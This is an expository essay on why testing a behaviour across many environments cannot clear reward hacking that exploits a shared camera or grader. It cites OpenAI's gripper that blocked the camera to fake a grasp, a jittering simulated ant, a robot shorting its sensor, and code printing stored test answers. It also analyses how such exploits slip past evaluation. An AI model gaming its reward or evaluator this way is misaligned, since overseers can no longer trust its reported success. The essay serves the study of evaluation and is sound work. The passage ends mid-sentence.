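# Why testing across environments cannot clear a behavior that exploits a shared sensor or grader

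## The invariance test and the assumption behind it

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to teach robots to walk and language models to write code. Its best-known weakness is that the program learns whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what the designers intended. This is usually called reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a paper on measuring it, describes agents that exploit shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective.

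The invariance test checks for reward hacking by changing the environment and seeing whether the behavior still succeeds. A trick that depends on a bug in one simulator should fail in another simulator or on a physical robot, while a real solution should still work. The test catches many tricks, but it relies on the easily overlooked assumption that whatever produces the reward is sound. If every test environment uses the same flawed camera or grader, a behavior that depends on the flaw can pass in all of them.

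### Environments and reward channels

The agent is the program that acts, and its policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. The environment, which roboticists also call the "domain", is everything the agent acts in, including the layout of the room, the objects, the physics and the task. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review of the field by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), describes an environment by parameters such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays. Training aims to maximize the expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less.

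The reward channel is everything that turns what happened into the number used in training. In a video game, the training code can read the score directly. A robot tidying a kitchen may need a camera, a success detector (a program that decides from the images whether the cup is on the shelf) and code that turns the decision into a number. For a language model, a second model or a person may judge the output. The observed reward is the number the channel produces. The true reward is what the designers would assign if they saw the outcome fully and judged it correctly. An exploit is a behavior that gets a high observed reward because of a flaw in the channel but would get a low true reward.

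An exploit can use a flaw in the environment or in the reward channel. A bug in one physics engine allows an environment-specific exploit, which works only where that engine runs. A flaw in a reward channel that all the environments in a test use allows a shared-channel exploit.

### The gripper in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a report on joint work with DeepMind, gives a small, clear example of a flawed channel. The team wanted to train agents without writing a reward function by hand. From time to time, a person watched two short video clips of the agent and picked the one that came closer to the goal. The software fitted a reward function to these choices, and the agent trained on that function. During training, the software selected more clips for the person to compare, choosing those for which its estimates were most uncertain.

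This often worked well. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgments, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

In a grasping task, a robot that was supposed to grasp items learned instead to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping on the video. This fooled the human evaluators. The learning algorithm worked correctly, since it found a behavior that people preferred. The fault was in the part of the reward channel between the object and the evaluators' judgment, because the video gave too little sense of depth to tell whether the manipulator was around the object or in front of it.

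OpenAI fixed the fault by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the evaluators to estimate depth. Although the lines were in the environment, they were there to inform the evaluators, so the fix counts as a change to the reward channel.

OpenAI reported no invariance test, so the following is reasoning about what one might have shown. The team might have swapped the block for a ball, changed the table, altered the friction or moved the object, while the camera stayed in place and people judged the same kind of video. A manipulator between the camera and the ball looks as much like a grasp as one between the camera and the block. The policy would have to find the line between camera and object again for each new position, but this is no harder than finding the object in order to pick it up. The behavior could therefore have generalized, with high observed reward in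 every variation, without the policy ever lifting the object.

Some changes might have exposed the trick by luck. For instance, an object much wider than the gripper would stick out on both sides and could look wrong to the evaluator. But this works only because the change happens to alter what the evaluator can see, and someone picking new objects and tables to test the policy has no particular reason to pick such a wide object.

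### Jakobi's argument

The reasoning behind the invariance test is older than deep learning. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) gives a careful early statement of it. Jakobi worked at the University of Sussex on artificial evolution, in which software breeds neural networks to control a robot, scores each one on a task, and makes altered copies of those that score best. The score, called fitness, serves as the reward. Evolution on a physical robot was slow, and one group had needed 65 hours to evolve a controller that only avoided collisions. Simulators were much faster, but controllers evolved in them often failed on real robots. Jakobi wanted to know which ones would cross this "reality gap".

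Jakobi's argument starts from the fact that a simulation models only some of the ways a robot interacts with the world. The designer picks the interactions that the behavior needs, such as how the wheels respond to the motors or how an infrared sensor responds to a wall. Jakobi calls these the base set, and the parts of the simulation that model them base set aspects. To run, the program must also fill the remaining gaps, and it does so with implementation aspects, which have no counterpart in reality. They can be subtle. If the designer knows only that a sensor returns some value between 0 and 13, the rule the simulator uses to choose the value is an implementation aspect.

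If the simulation models the base set aspects accurately, a controller that relies only on those aspects will behave the same way in the simulation and the real world, because the two do not differ in anything it relies on. If a controller relies on an implementation aspect, it will probably fail on the robot.

To evolve only reliable controllers, Jakobi scores each one over several trials and changes every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on any of these aspects does well in some trials and badly in others, so one that scores high in all of them, which Jakobi calls "reliably fit", cannot depend on any. No designer models even the base set perfectly, so he also varies the base set aspects a little, and reliably fit controllers must therefore tolerate small errors. Such a controller should transfer to the robot however crude the simulation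 was, but evolution may not find one if the variation is too great.

Jakobi had learned from a failure that the variation has to happen between trials. In experiments from 1995, he and his colleagues added more noise to a simulation than the real robot would encounter. Some controllers evolved to use the extra noise, scored reliably well in simulation and then failed badly on the robot. Each reading was random, but the noise was present in every trial, so a controller could rely on it. He concluded that the method works only if there is "nothing that all instances of a particular implementation aspect have in common".

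Jakobi tested the idea on two robots. The first was a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, which had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light shone on, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulator had about 300 lines of code. It used two straight corridors instead of a T-junction and moved the virtual robot from one to the other. Corridor width, starting angle and the length of the lit stretch all varied from trial to trial. On the physical robot, the evolved controller succeeded in all 60 trials. The second robot had to steer by camera towards a white triangle and away from a square, under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. Earlier controllers, evolved directly on that robot, had been about 80% reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps. The controller from Jakobi's simulation succeeded in 195 of 200 trials.

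In these trials, Jakobi counted a controller as having transferred if the robot displayed the behavior he had set out to evolve, whether or not it matched the simulated fitness score. He filmed the Khepera from above and looked at its paths. For the triangle task, he used an automatic rule based on where the robot ended up, and checked by inspection that the rule agreed with ordinary notions of success. The hardware trials therefore changed both the environment and how he judged the outcome.

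### Domain randomization and simulation optimization bias

Later roboticists took up the same idea under the name domain randomization, which the review by Muratore and colleagues traces to Jakobi's work. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on crude computer-generated images. They randomized textures, lights, camera position and the clutter on the table, hoping the real world would look to the network like "just another variation". On real photographs, the detector located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. The camera supplied the network's input but had no part in the scoring, which compared the network's answer with the object's true position in the simulator.

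The gain can be large for policies. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) reports success rates above 90% for a digging policy, both in a second simulator that models soil more accurately and on a real excavator. Without the main randomization, the rate was below 20%.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, put a formula to the problem that randomization is meant to cure. Write $J(\theta,\xi)$ for the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ in an environment with parameters $\xi$. Training samples $n$ environments and looks for the policy with the best average return over them, $\hat J_n(\theta)$. The simulation optimization bias is

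$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

The first term is the winning policy's average score in the environments used to select it. The second is the best score any policy can achieve over the whole range of environments. The difference, which is the expected bias, is never negative, because the winning policy wins partly by fitting chance features of the sample. The expected bias also never increases as $n$ grows. An average over $n+1$ environments equals the average of all the averages that leave one environment out, and the best score on this combined average cannot exceed the average of the separate best scores.

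Both terms use the same reward function, though. The randomized parameters $\xi$ control how the environment responds to the agent, and a reward function that is wrong in every environment adds nothing to the bias.

### An exploit that the test catches

Changing the environment can expose an exploit when the flaw it relies on lies in the environment. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot and a simulation of it. The reward was the distance the body had moved in the desired direction since the last step. In early experiments, some policies earned high reward in simulation by jittering the feet very fast, which pushed the simulated robot forward. On the physical robot, where an overhead webcam measured progress, the same motion produced no such movement. The reward formula had correctly measured the simulated body's progress. Only the simulated contact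 between foot and floor was wrong, and moving to a real floor removed that fault.

The team then fixed the simulation by changing two settings for the softness and damping of contacts so that rapid motor commands no longer made the simulated robot slide along the ground. This produced a patched environment, which is a copy with a suspected flaw removed. Comparing a behavior's score before and after a patch is a more targeted form of the invariance test because it changes the suspected flaw itself.

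Patching the environment can also show that a failure was not the policy's fault. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found benchmark episodes in which a policy had placed an object properly and the simulator then threw it out at several meters per second. Their tool replays an episode exactly, then reruns it with one physics solver setting changed. Across five models, the ranking in the repaired engine followed the ranking on a real robot. In software tasks, the flaw may be a leaked answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes stripping training repositories of later commit history and other files that could expose the reference solution.

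In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a soft robotic fish in a fluid model that computes thrust from tail speed alone. Tail speed is proportional to amplitude times frequency, so a tiny, fast flutter produces the same thrust in the model as a broad, slow stroke. Policies with direct control of the motor settled on the flutter. The team expected it to fail in water but never ran such a policy on the fish, so that failure is untested. They instead capped the frequency, and the capped policy swam to targets in a pool. They suggest that "a reinforcement learning policy will exploit whatever its simulator cannot distinguish", though they grant that their experiments do not prove it. The gripper exploited a human evaluator in the same way, because the evaluator could not distinguish covering from grasping.

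### Transfer and legitimacy

Jakobi claims that a reliably fit behavior will transfer. Concluding that a behavior which transfers must be legitimate, meaning that it earns its reward by doing the task, takes a further step. That step is tempting because behaviors that exploit simulator bugs are illegitimate and also fail to transfer. The jittering ant, for example, neither walked nor transferred.

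Work on current systems comes close to taking this step, usually with a qualification. *From Digital to Physical* (2026), on software agents that develop robot policies, reports that the policies kept their advantage on physical robots in two laboratories. It interprets this as a sign of real structure in the task rather than "simulator-specific reward or evaluation artefacts". The qualifier "simulator-specific" matters because an artefact shared by the simulator and the laboratory would survive the move. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating in programming tasks, is more cautious, saying that if a solution passes both the visible tests and a hidden set, "we would hope that it is legitimate". In its experiments, some solutions that passed both were not legitimate, and it warns researchers who want to catch every case against using a full pass as their first filter. Akter, Shihab and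 Sharma (2026) apply the broader idea in their Evaluator Stress Test, which they call "invariance-based" and use to separate sensitivity to formatting or physics bugs from improvements in content.

Jakobi states the condition under which a controller that transfers to the robot also performs the intended task. If the fitness criterion is "set up correctly", he says, then every controller that robustly performs the task will be reliably fit, and vice versa. The argument depends on the converse, that every reliably fit controller robustly performs the task. If that holds, random variation in the simulation makes the task performance transfer to the robot. If it doesn't, random variation still produces transfer, but the behavior that transfers is whatever scored well, whether or not it performs the task.

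In his own experiments, the condition was easy to meet. For the triangle task, the score was 100 minus the final distance between robot and triangle. The simulator took that distance from its own coordinates, so a controller had no observer to mislead. The gripper's score, however, came from a person watching a video. Randomizing the tables and objects would have selected for policies that reliably looked as if they were grasping, and a physical robot filmed from the same angle could still have looked that way. Varying the trials cannot show that the criterion is set up correctly, because every trial uses the same criterion.

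## Why success in many environments cannot rule out a shared flaw

Jakobi's trials could not check their own scoring criterion, and the same limit applies to any invariance test whose environments share a reward channel. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The same reward channel decides in every test environment whether the behavior passed.
2. A behavior that exploits a flaw in this channel passes wherever the flaw works.
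3. The test changes only things that the flaw does not depend on, so the flaw works in every environment.
4. A result supports one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a shared-channel exploit passes in one environment after another, just as a real solution does. By premise 4, repeated passes therefore give no reason to prefer "real solution" to "shared-channel exploit". Any reasons an engineer had for preferring one of them before the test remain unchanged.

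The argument does not show that such exploits are common. A team that has good reasons to trust its camera or grader can keep trusting it, but passing tests in many environments is not one of those reasons. Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute, because some flaws depend on the environment.

### Three explanations for a run of passes

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows what testing in a new environment can and cannot distinguish. Suppose a behavior earns high reward in training. Before testing, an engineer assigns a probability of 0.6 that it is legitimate, 0.3 that it is an environment-specific exploit, and 0.1 that it is a shared-channel exploit. A legitimate behavior passes in the new environment with probability 0.95, since even a good grasp sometimes slips. An environment-specific exploit passes with probability 0.2, because the new environment may contain the same bug.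 A shared-channel exploit also passes with probability 0.95.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of the observed result if that explanation is true. It then rescales the products so they add up to one.

| Passes in a row | Legitimate | Environment-specific exploit | Shared-channel exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
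| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.083 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.019 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 0.854 | 0.004 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.0002 | 0.143 |

The test all but eliminates the environment-specific exploit. The probability that the behavior is legitimate rises from 0.6 to 0.857, but the probability of a shared-channel exploit also rises, from 0.1 to 0.143. Both rise by the same factor, so the odds remain 6 to 1 in favor of legitimate behavior, and a hundred more passes would not change them.

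For $n$ passes, the odds between the survivors are

$$\frac{P(\text{legitimate}\mid n\text{ passes})}{P(\text{shared}\mid n\text{ passes})}=\frac{P(\text{legitimate})}{P(\text{shared})}\times\left(\frac{p_L}{p_S}\right)^{n},$$

where $p_L$ and $p_S$ are the chances that a legitimate behavior and a shared-channel exploit pass in one environment. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, measures how much a single pass favors legitimacy. In the example it is exactly 1.

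Honest work may well be less likely to pass than an exploit. Doing a task is often harder than appearing to do it, and a gripper can cover an object on the video more easily than it can hold it. If the exploit passes with probability 0.99 and honest work with probability 0.80, each pass is evidence against honesty. Five passes cut the odds in favor of honest work from 6 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and after nine the exploit is the more probable explanation. A failure is strong evidence of honesty, because honest work fails 20% of the time and the exploit only 1%. With four passes and one failure, the probability that the behavior is legitimate is about 0.98.

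The calculation assumes that, under each explanation, results in different environments are independent. This assumption fails if all five rooms are built in the same physics engine. All five would share any bug in the engine, so five passes provide no more evidence than one. The probability of an environment-specific exploit is then about 0.10 instead of 0.0002. This is a good reason to test in different simulators and on real hardware, but doing so does not help rule out a flaw in a camera used in all of them.

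The starting probabilities matter more than the number of environments. If the engineer had put the chance of a shared-channel exploit at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the odds after five passes would be about 600 to 1 that the behavior is legitimate. That is enough for many purposes, but almost all of that confidence would come from what the engineer already knew about the channel.

### Which rival explanation does a new environment exclude?

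Scientists often try to obtain the same finding by different means, a practice that philosophers call robustness analysis. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier methods had not ruled out. Schupbach rejects the common view that the methods should be independent of one another.

The leading example is Brownian motion, the constant, irregular movement of small particles in a fluid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen from one kind of plant and suspected that the unusual size and shape of the grains caused it. Pollen from other plants also moved, which excluded that explanation. Powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, moved too, which excluded a vital force in living matter. Later experimenters changed the container, the liquid and the lighting. The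 physicist Jean Perrin finally concluded that the motion came from within the fluid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied. Many of these experiments were nearly identical, but each was useful because it could exclude a particular rival explanation.

Schupbach gives this a formula. Let $E$ be the earlier findings and $R_n$ the new one. Let $H$ be the favored explanation, $H'$ a rival that makes the new finding very improbable, and $C$ everything else. If the three exclude one another and $H$ makes the new finding nearly certain, then

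$$\frac{P(H\mid E, R_n)}{P(H\mid E)}\approx\frac{P(H)P(E\mid H)+P(H')P(E\mid H')+P(C)P(E\mid C)}{P(H)P(E\mid H)+P(C)P(E, R_n\mid C)}.$$

The term for $H'$ appears only in the numerator, and its absence from the denominator is what raises the probability of $H$.

In this scheme, the three explanations of a passing behavior are legitimacy ($H$), an environment-specific exploit ($H'$) and a shared-channel exploit ($C$). Suppose there are no earlier findings and, for simplicity, that legitimate behavior and the shared-channel exploit always pass while the environment-specific exploit always fails. The formula then gives a ratio of $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, so a pass raises the probability of legitimacy from 0.6 to 0.857. It raises the probability of a shared-channel exploit by the same factor. Another pass of the same kind has a ratio of 1 because the first already ruled out $H'$.

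Schupbach also mentions a case in which biologists did vary their means of observation. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure, which biologists named the mesosome. They later found that its presence depended on how they had prepared the sample, and concluded that the preparation had produced it. The preparation was part of the means of observation, much as a camera is part of a reward channel. If they had looked only at more kinds of bacteria, all prepared the same way, they might have kept finding mesosomes.

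Counting the differences between environments is therefore a poor way to judge a test. A robot may be scored as successful with fifty tables, a hundred textures and a wide range of friction values, but this does not show whether it did the task or only appeared to on camera. Moving only the camera may test that directly. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* makes the related point that lines of scientific evidence can depend on different materials, assumptions or theories and still lack the independence that a robustness argument needs.

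*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) points out that a person's weight explains the number on a bathroom scale only if the scale works. Likewise, the legitimate explanation for a pass in an invariance test is that the robot did the task and the channel reported it correctly. Changing the table tests the claim about the robot but not the claim about the channel.

Harris accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Perrin's but doubts that it extends to many cases where several models agree. A result that appears in several epidemiological models is a fact about the models, and to explain it by what happens in the world, one must also assume that the models are adequate. This is another reason for caution about tests run only in simulation. The shared-channel problem is separate, because it also arises when the same faulty camera watches a physical robot.

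### The causes of the observed reward

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives a causal form of the invariance test and proves theorems about what that test finds. It uses data from several environments, each with measurements of a target variable $Y$ and other variables that may cause it. The test does not require knowing what changed between environments.

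Their method rests on the idea that a complete set of direct causes determines the target in the same way everywhere. In symbols,

$$Y^e=g\big(X^e_{S^*},\varepsilon^e\big),$$

where $e$ labels the environment, $S^*$ is the set of direct causes and $\varepsilon^e$ is random noise. The noise is independent of the causes and has the same distribution in every environment. The values of the causes may change freely between environments, but the function $g$ may not. Most of the paper deals with linear models, in which $g$ is a weighted sum.

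The procedure goes through every subset of the variables and tests whether the subset's relation to $Y$ is the same in all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and reports the variables that all the remaining subsets have in common. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most $\alpha$, then the reported set $\hat S$ satisfies

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

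The true set $S^*$ is one of the subsets tested, and it passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If it passes, any variable common to all the passing subsets must belong to $S^*$.

With data from a single environment, the method cannot identify any causes. Adding environments may enlarge the set of causes it can identify in principle, and never shrinks it. But Peters and colleagues point out that changing a variable unrelated to all the others reveals nothing about the causes of the target. They also show that, for certain causal structures, a single change to a well-chosen cause is enough to identify every direct cause.

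All this holds provided that no environment intervenes on the target $Y$ itself. The experimenter may change the causes of $Y$ or unrelated variables, but not the mechanism that turns those causes into $Y$.

Peters and colleagues do not discuss rewards, so what follows is reasoning from their theorem and not one of their results. Let the target be the observed reward $\hat R$ of the grasping robot. In a simplified model,

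$$\hat R=f(G,B,\varepsilon),$$

where $G$ records whether the gripper holds the object and $B$ whether it blocks the camera's view of it. The evaluators give high marks in either case. New tables, objects and friction values change how often $G$ and $B$ occur. They leave $f$ alone, because the camera and the evaluators stay the same. The condition therefore holds, and blocking the view is as much a cause of the observed reward as holding the object is.

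If someone recorded $B$ as a variable and the environments varied enough, the procedure could correctly list $B$ among the causes of the observed reward, and adding more environments would only strengthen that result. But the designers care about the true reward, which depends on $G$ and not on $B$. Stability across environments separates the causes of the observed reward from variables that merely accompany it, but it does not show which of those causes the designers wanted and which exploit the sensor.

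In the usual invariance test, the engineer records the observed reward and perhaps a few facts about each environment, but doesn't think to record whether the gripper blocks the view. A high score in every environment then shows that the behavior triggers some stable cause of reward, but not which one.

Replacing the camera would change $f$, which counts as an intervention on the target. Such interventions are a nuisance in causal discovery. When experimenters suspect that they have occurred in a few environments, Peters and colleagues suggest relaxing the test to keep any set of variables whose relation to the target is stable in all but a few environments. But an engineer looking for exploits would want to focus on the environment with the new camera, because that is where covering the object might stop earning reward, and the relaxed test could set that environment aside.

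Goddard, Du and Xiang (2024), in *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data*, address this difficulty for targets with two values, such as success and failure. They point out that the invariance principle, and the methods built on it, fail when the mechanism behind the target changes. Their alternative uses another variable that depends on the target. If that variable's average value, given the target and certain other variables, follows the same rule in every environment, it can help predict the target even when the target's own mechanism changes. Because the method still needs a relation that holds in every environment, it suggests that, for a reward channel, an engineer who changes the camera still needs some other reliable evidence of whether the robot did the task.

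### Agreement as evidence that the instrument works

One objection is that when the same grader approves a behavior in many environments, we should trust both the grader and the behavior more, because a broken grader would give erratic results.

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) presents a model in which this can happen. A hypothesis makes a testable consequence more probable, and an instrument reports whether the consequence holds. The observer does not know whether the instrument is reliable. A reliable instrument always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability $a$, whether or not the consequence holds.

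Suppose that the observer receives two positive reports about the same consequence. It seems obvious that reports from two separate instruments should carry more weight than two from one instrument. Bovens and Hartmann prove that this is not always so. Write $r$ for the probability that an instrument is reliable. Two instruments give more support only if

$$2(1-a)(1-r)<1 .$$

In one of their cases, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, and $r$ and $a$ are both 0.2. The consequence has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Two positive reports from a single instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 0.77.

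A randomizer with $a=0.2$ would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so repeated positive reports from a single instrument raise the probability that it is reliable. With these numbers, that probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.38 after one positive report and to about 0.76 after two. Trust in separate instruments grows more slowly because each has only its own report and the other's agreement to support it.

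An invariance test checks whether a behavior succeeds in each environment, but the same channel reports every result. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, these successes are different consequences of one hypothesis. They show that a second positive report always raises the probability of the hypothesis when it comes from a separate instrument, but can lower it when it comes from the same instrument. A drop is most likely when the observer had little trust in the instrument, an unreliable instrument would usually give a positive report anyway, and the consequence is not very probable even if the hypothesis is true.

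The numbers used earlier for an easy exploit fall in this range. Suppose a legitimate behavior truly succeeds in a given environment with probability 0.80 and an illegitimate one with probability 0.05, while an unreliable channel approves either one with probability 0.99. If legitimacy and the reliability of the channel each start at 0.5, Bovens and Hartmann's formulas show that the first pass raises the probability of legitimacy to about 0.63 and the second lowers it to about 0.62. Further passes keep lowering it, because a reliable channel would sometimes fail even a legitimate behavior, so a long run of passes suggests that the channel approves almost everything.

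The randomizer is also a poor model of most broken instruments. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, replaces it with a systematically biased source, and the advantage of relying on a single source disappears. In one example, a statistician runs the same calculation twice on the same data. If the data are misleading, both runs mislead in the same way, so their agreement is not evidence that the data are sound.

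In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Claveau suggests that physicists would have been indifferent to a rerun with the same apparatus, because they already suspected a systematic error, which a careful rerun would have reproduced. The ICARUS collaboration measured the same neutrino beam with a different detector, so its result could differ from OPERA's if OPERA's detector was at fault, which is the explanation physicists later accepted.

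In Claveau's model, a source is reliable, biased toward yes or biased toward no, and a biased source always gives the same answer. Once a source has given one positive report, a second is certain, so it adds no evidence. If the hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.5, the source has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source has a 0.2 chance of being biased toward yes, one positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to about 0.69. A second from the same source leaves it there, while one from an independent source raises it to about 0.84. If an unreliable source instead answered at random, with a 0.2 chance of yes each time, a second positive report from the same source would raise the probability to about 0.88. The single source's advantage over two independent ones therefore depends entirely on assuming that an unreliable source would eventually contradict itself.

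Claveau also allows sources to be partly independent and finds that a little more independence can sometimes reduce support, though only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replies that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that these cases vanish under a simpler measure. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider reliable sources that make occasional errors and biased sources that tend to give positive reports but don't always do so, as a study funded by a drug's maker might. In their model, too, two reports from one source sometimes give more support than reports from two sources, depending on how strongly a positive report from a biased source favors the hypothesis compared with one from a reliable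 source.

So the objection depends on what kind of flaw a reward channel is likely to have. Some graders err at random, and with those, a run of passes is good evidence that a behavior did not succeed through a few lucky verdicts. But training tends to remove exploits that depend on luck. A behavior that fools the grader half the time earns about half the reward of one that fools it every time, so training favors the second. The exploits that remain after training therefore mostly work consistently, which makes them much more like Claveau's biased source than like a randomizer.

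A reward channel's flaws are also harder to notice than those of Claveau's biased source. That source gives a positive report regardless of the truth, so an engineer could expose it by testing it on an obvious failure. The evaluators who watched the gripper would presumably have rejected a robot that knocked the object off the table, but they misjudged one kind of behavior, and training selected for it. A good record on ordinary successes and failures is therefore little evidence that a reward channel will correctly judge the behaviors that training has selected for their high scores.

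### Variation that breaks the flaw

Another objection is to premise 3. An exploit of a flaw in a camera or grader usually works only under certain conditions, so if the test varies the environment enough, the exploit will fail in some of the variations.

Changing the environment can expose many flaws. A wide object, for example, could expose the gripper's trick. Switching to history questions might expose a grader that gives too much credit to answers full of equations, since equations would look out of place there. These flaws depend on geometry or content, so they lie partly in how the channel and the environment fit together.

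In the calculation, such a flaw means a lower $p_S$. Suppose each new environment has an even chance of breaking the exploit, so the exploit passes with probability 0.5 while honest work passes with probability 0.95. Five passes then raise the odds for legitimacy from 6 to 1 to almost 150 to 1. If the exploit passes with probability 0.75, five passes raise the odds to only about 20 to 1. The invariance test gives evidence about a shared-channel exploit to the extent that the changes would have broken it.

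Without knowing the flaw, nobody knows how likely a change of environment is to break an exploit that relies on it. A grader that rewards a confident tone may do so for history as well as for mathematics. An engineer who changes the topic a thousand times might assume that this is likely to break an unknown exploit, but for this flaw the chance is close to zero.

Success across environments is even weaker evidence if training used the same kind of variation. As with Jakobi's controllers, variation during training selects for behaviors that do not depend on what varies, and these can include exploits. If the training objects come in all widths, a trick that works only for narrow ones earns less reward, so training favors tricks that work for every width. A test with objects from the same range then repeats conditions the exploit already handles. The test needs variations that training did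 not include to have a good chance of breaking the exploit.

Even then, the choice of variation matters more than the amount. An engineer who suspects that the gripper is hiding the object can test this directly by using a wide object or moving the camera. One such trial may reveal more than hundreds with new wallpaper. The objection is therefore a good reason to design environments around suspected flaws, but a much weaker reason to trust a large number of environments chosen without any flaw in mind.

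### Graders that define the task

The last objection is that the reward cannot be wrong. If the task is only to satisfy the grader, any behavior that satisfies the grader completes the task, and a shared-channel exploit is impossible by definition.

This is right for some tasks. In a computer game played for points, the program's count may be final, so players who find an unexpected way to score have still scored. The shared-channel explanation can then be removed from the calculation. If the engineer divides its probability proportionally between the other two explanations, the probability of legitimacy starts at about 0.67, and five passes of the invariance test raise it to 0.9998.

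Whether a grader has this authority depends on the people who use it. One way to tell is to ask what they would do after seeing how the behavior earned its score. OpenAI's team changed the scene to stop the gripper's trick, so they plainly did not think the evaluators' approval was the task. If the designers would instead keep the grader unchanged and accept the result, the observed reward and the true reward are the same.

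Whether a behavior exploits a grader can depend on what the grader's user wants. Suppose automatic tests decide a programming contest, and a program passes by recognizing the test inputs and printing stored answers. If the rules count only the tests, the program has won. But the same result would mislead a company that runs the tests because it wants working software. The company could change the programming language, the computer and the wording of the assignment, and the program would still pass as long as the tests used inputs for which it had stored answers.

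## What extra information separates true from corrupted reward

Ruling out a flaw in a shared reward channel requires information that testing in more environments cannot provide. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that an agent that sees only the observed reward cannot, in general, learn the true reward. The paper then gives conditions under which the agent can learn it, mainly that the agent can check a situation's reward from outside that situation.

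### True reward, corruption and regret

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the one the agent sees:

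$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

They call this a corrupt reward Markov decision process. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 when the robot is in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in uncorrupted states. The same function can describe a flaw anywhere in the reward channel.

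Regret measures an agent's performance by the true reward it misses because it does not know which world it is in. If the best policy for a world would collect 100 units of true reward and the agent collects 30, its regret is 70. The agent's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world it considers possible.

### Two worlds with the same observations

Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem (Theorem 11) shows that if an agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

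The proof gives every world $\mu$ a twin. The twin reverses the true reward, and its corruption function cancels the reversal:

$$\dot R^-(s)=1-\dot R(s),\qquad C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x).$$

The observed reward in the twin is $C_s(1-(1-\dot R(s)))$, which equals $\hat R(s)$. A policy chooses its actions from what it observes, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. Each step with true reward $\dot R(s)$ in one world has true reward $1-\dot R(s)$ in the other, so the two worlds' true rewards over $t$ steps add up to $t$.

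Let $G$ be the policy's expected true total in $\mu$, and let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get there. The highest possible total in the twin is $t-m$. The policy's regret is $M-G$ in $\mu$ and $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$ in the twin. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one is at least half of $M-m$. Choosing the world in which $M-m$ is largest completes the proof, because that difference is the largest regret any policy can have.

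For example, suppose the robot can bake in the kitchen or stand in the shower, and it observes a reward of 1 for either. In the first world, baking is worth 1, showering is worth 0, and the shower corrupts the sensor. In the twin, the values are swapped and the kitchen corrupts the sensor. A robot that bakes for 100 steps has no regret in the first world and a regret of 100 in the twin. A robot that splits those steps equally has a regret of 50 in each, and no policy can guarantee less.

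Any designer would dismiss the twin in which the robot should stand in the shower all day, but doing so requires knowledge that the observed rewards do not contain. Everitt and colleagues say the theorem is not surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. Trusting a channel therefore requires some assumption about its errors.

### Adding environments leaves the twins identical

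The proof extends directly to tests in many environments, although Everitt and colleagues do not state this extension. The twin changes the true reward and the corruption function but leaves the transition function alone. Suppose a test uses $m$ environments with different transition functions and the same $\dot R$ and $C$. If $h_e$ is the record of states, actions and observed rewards in environment $e$, then

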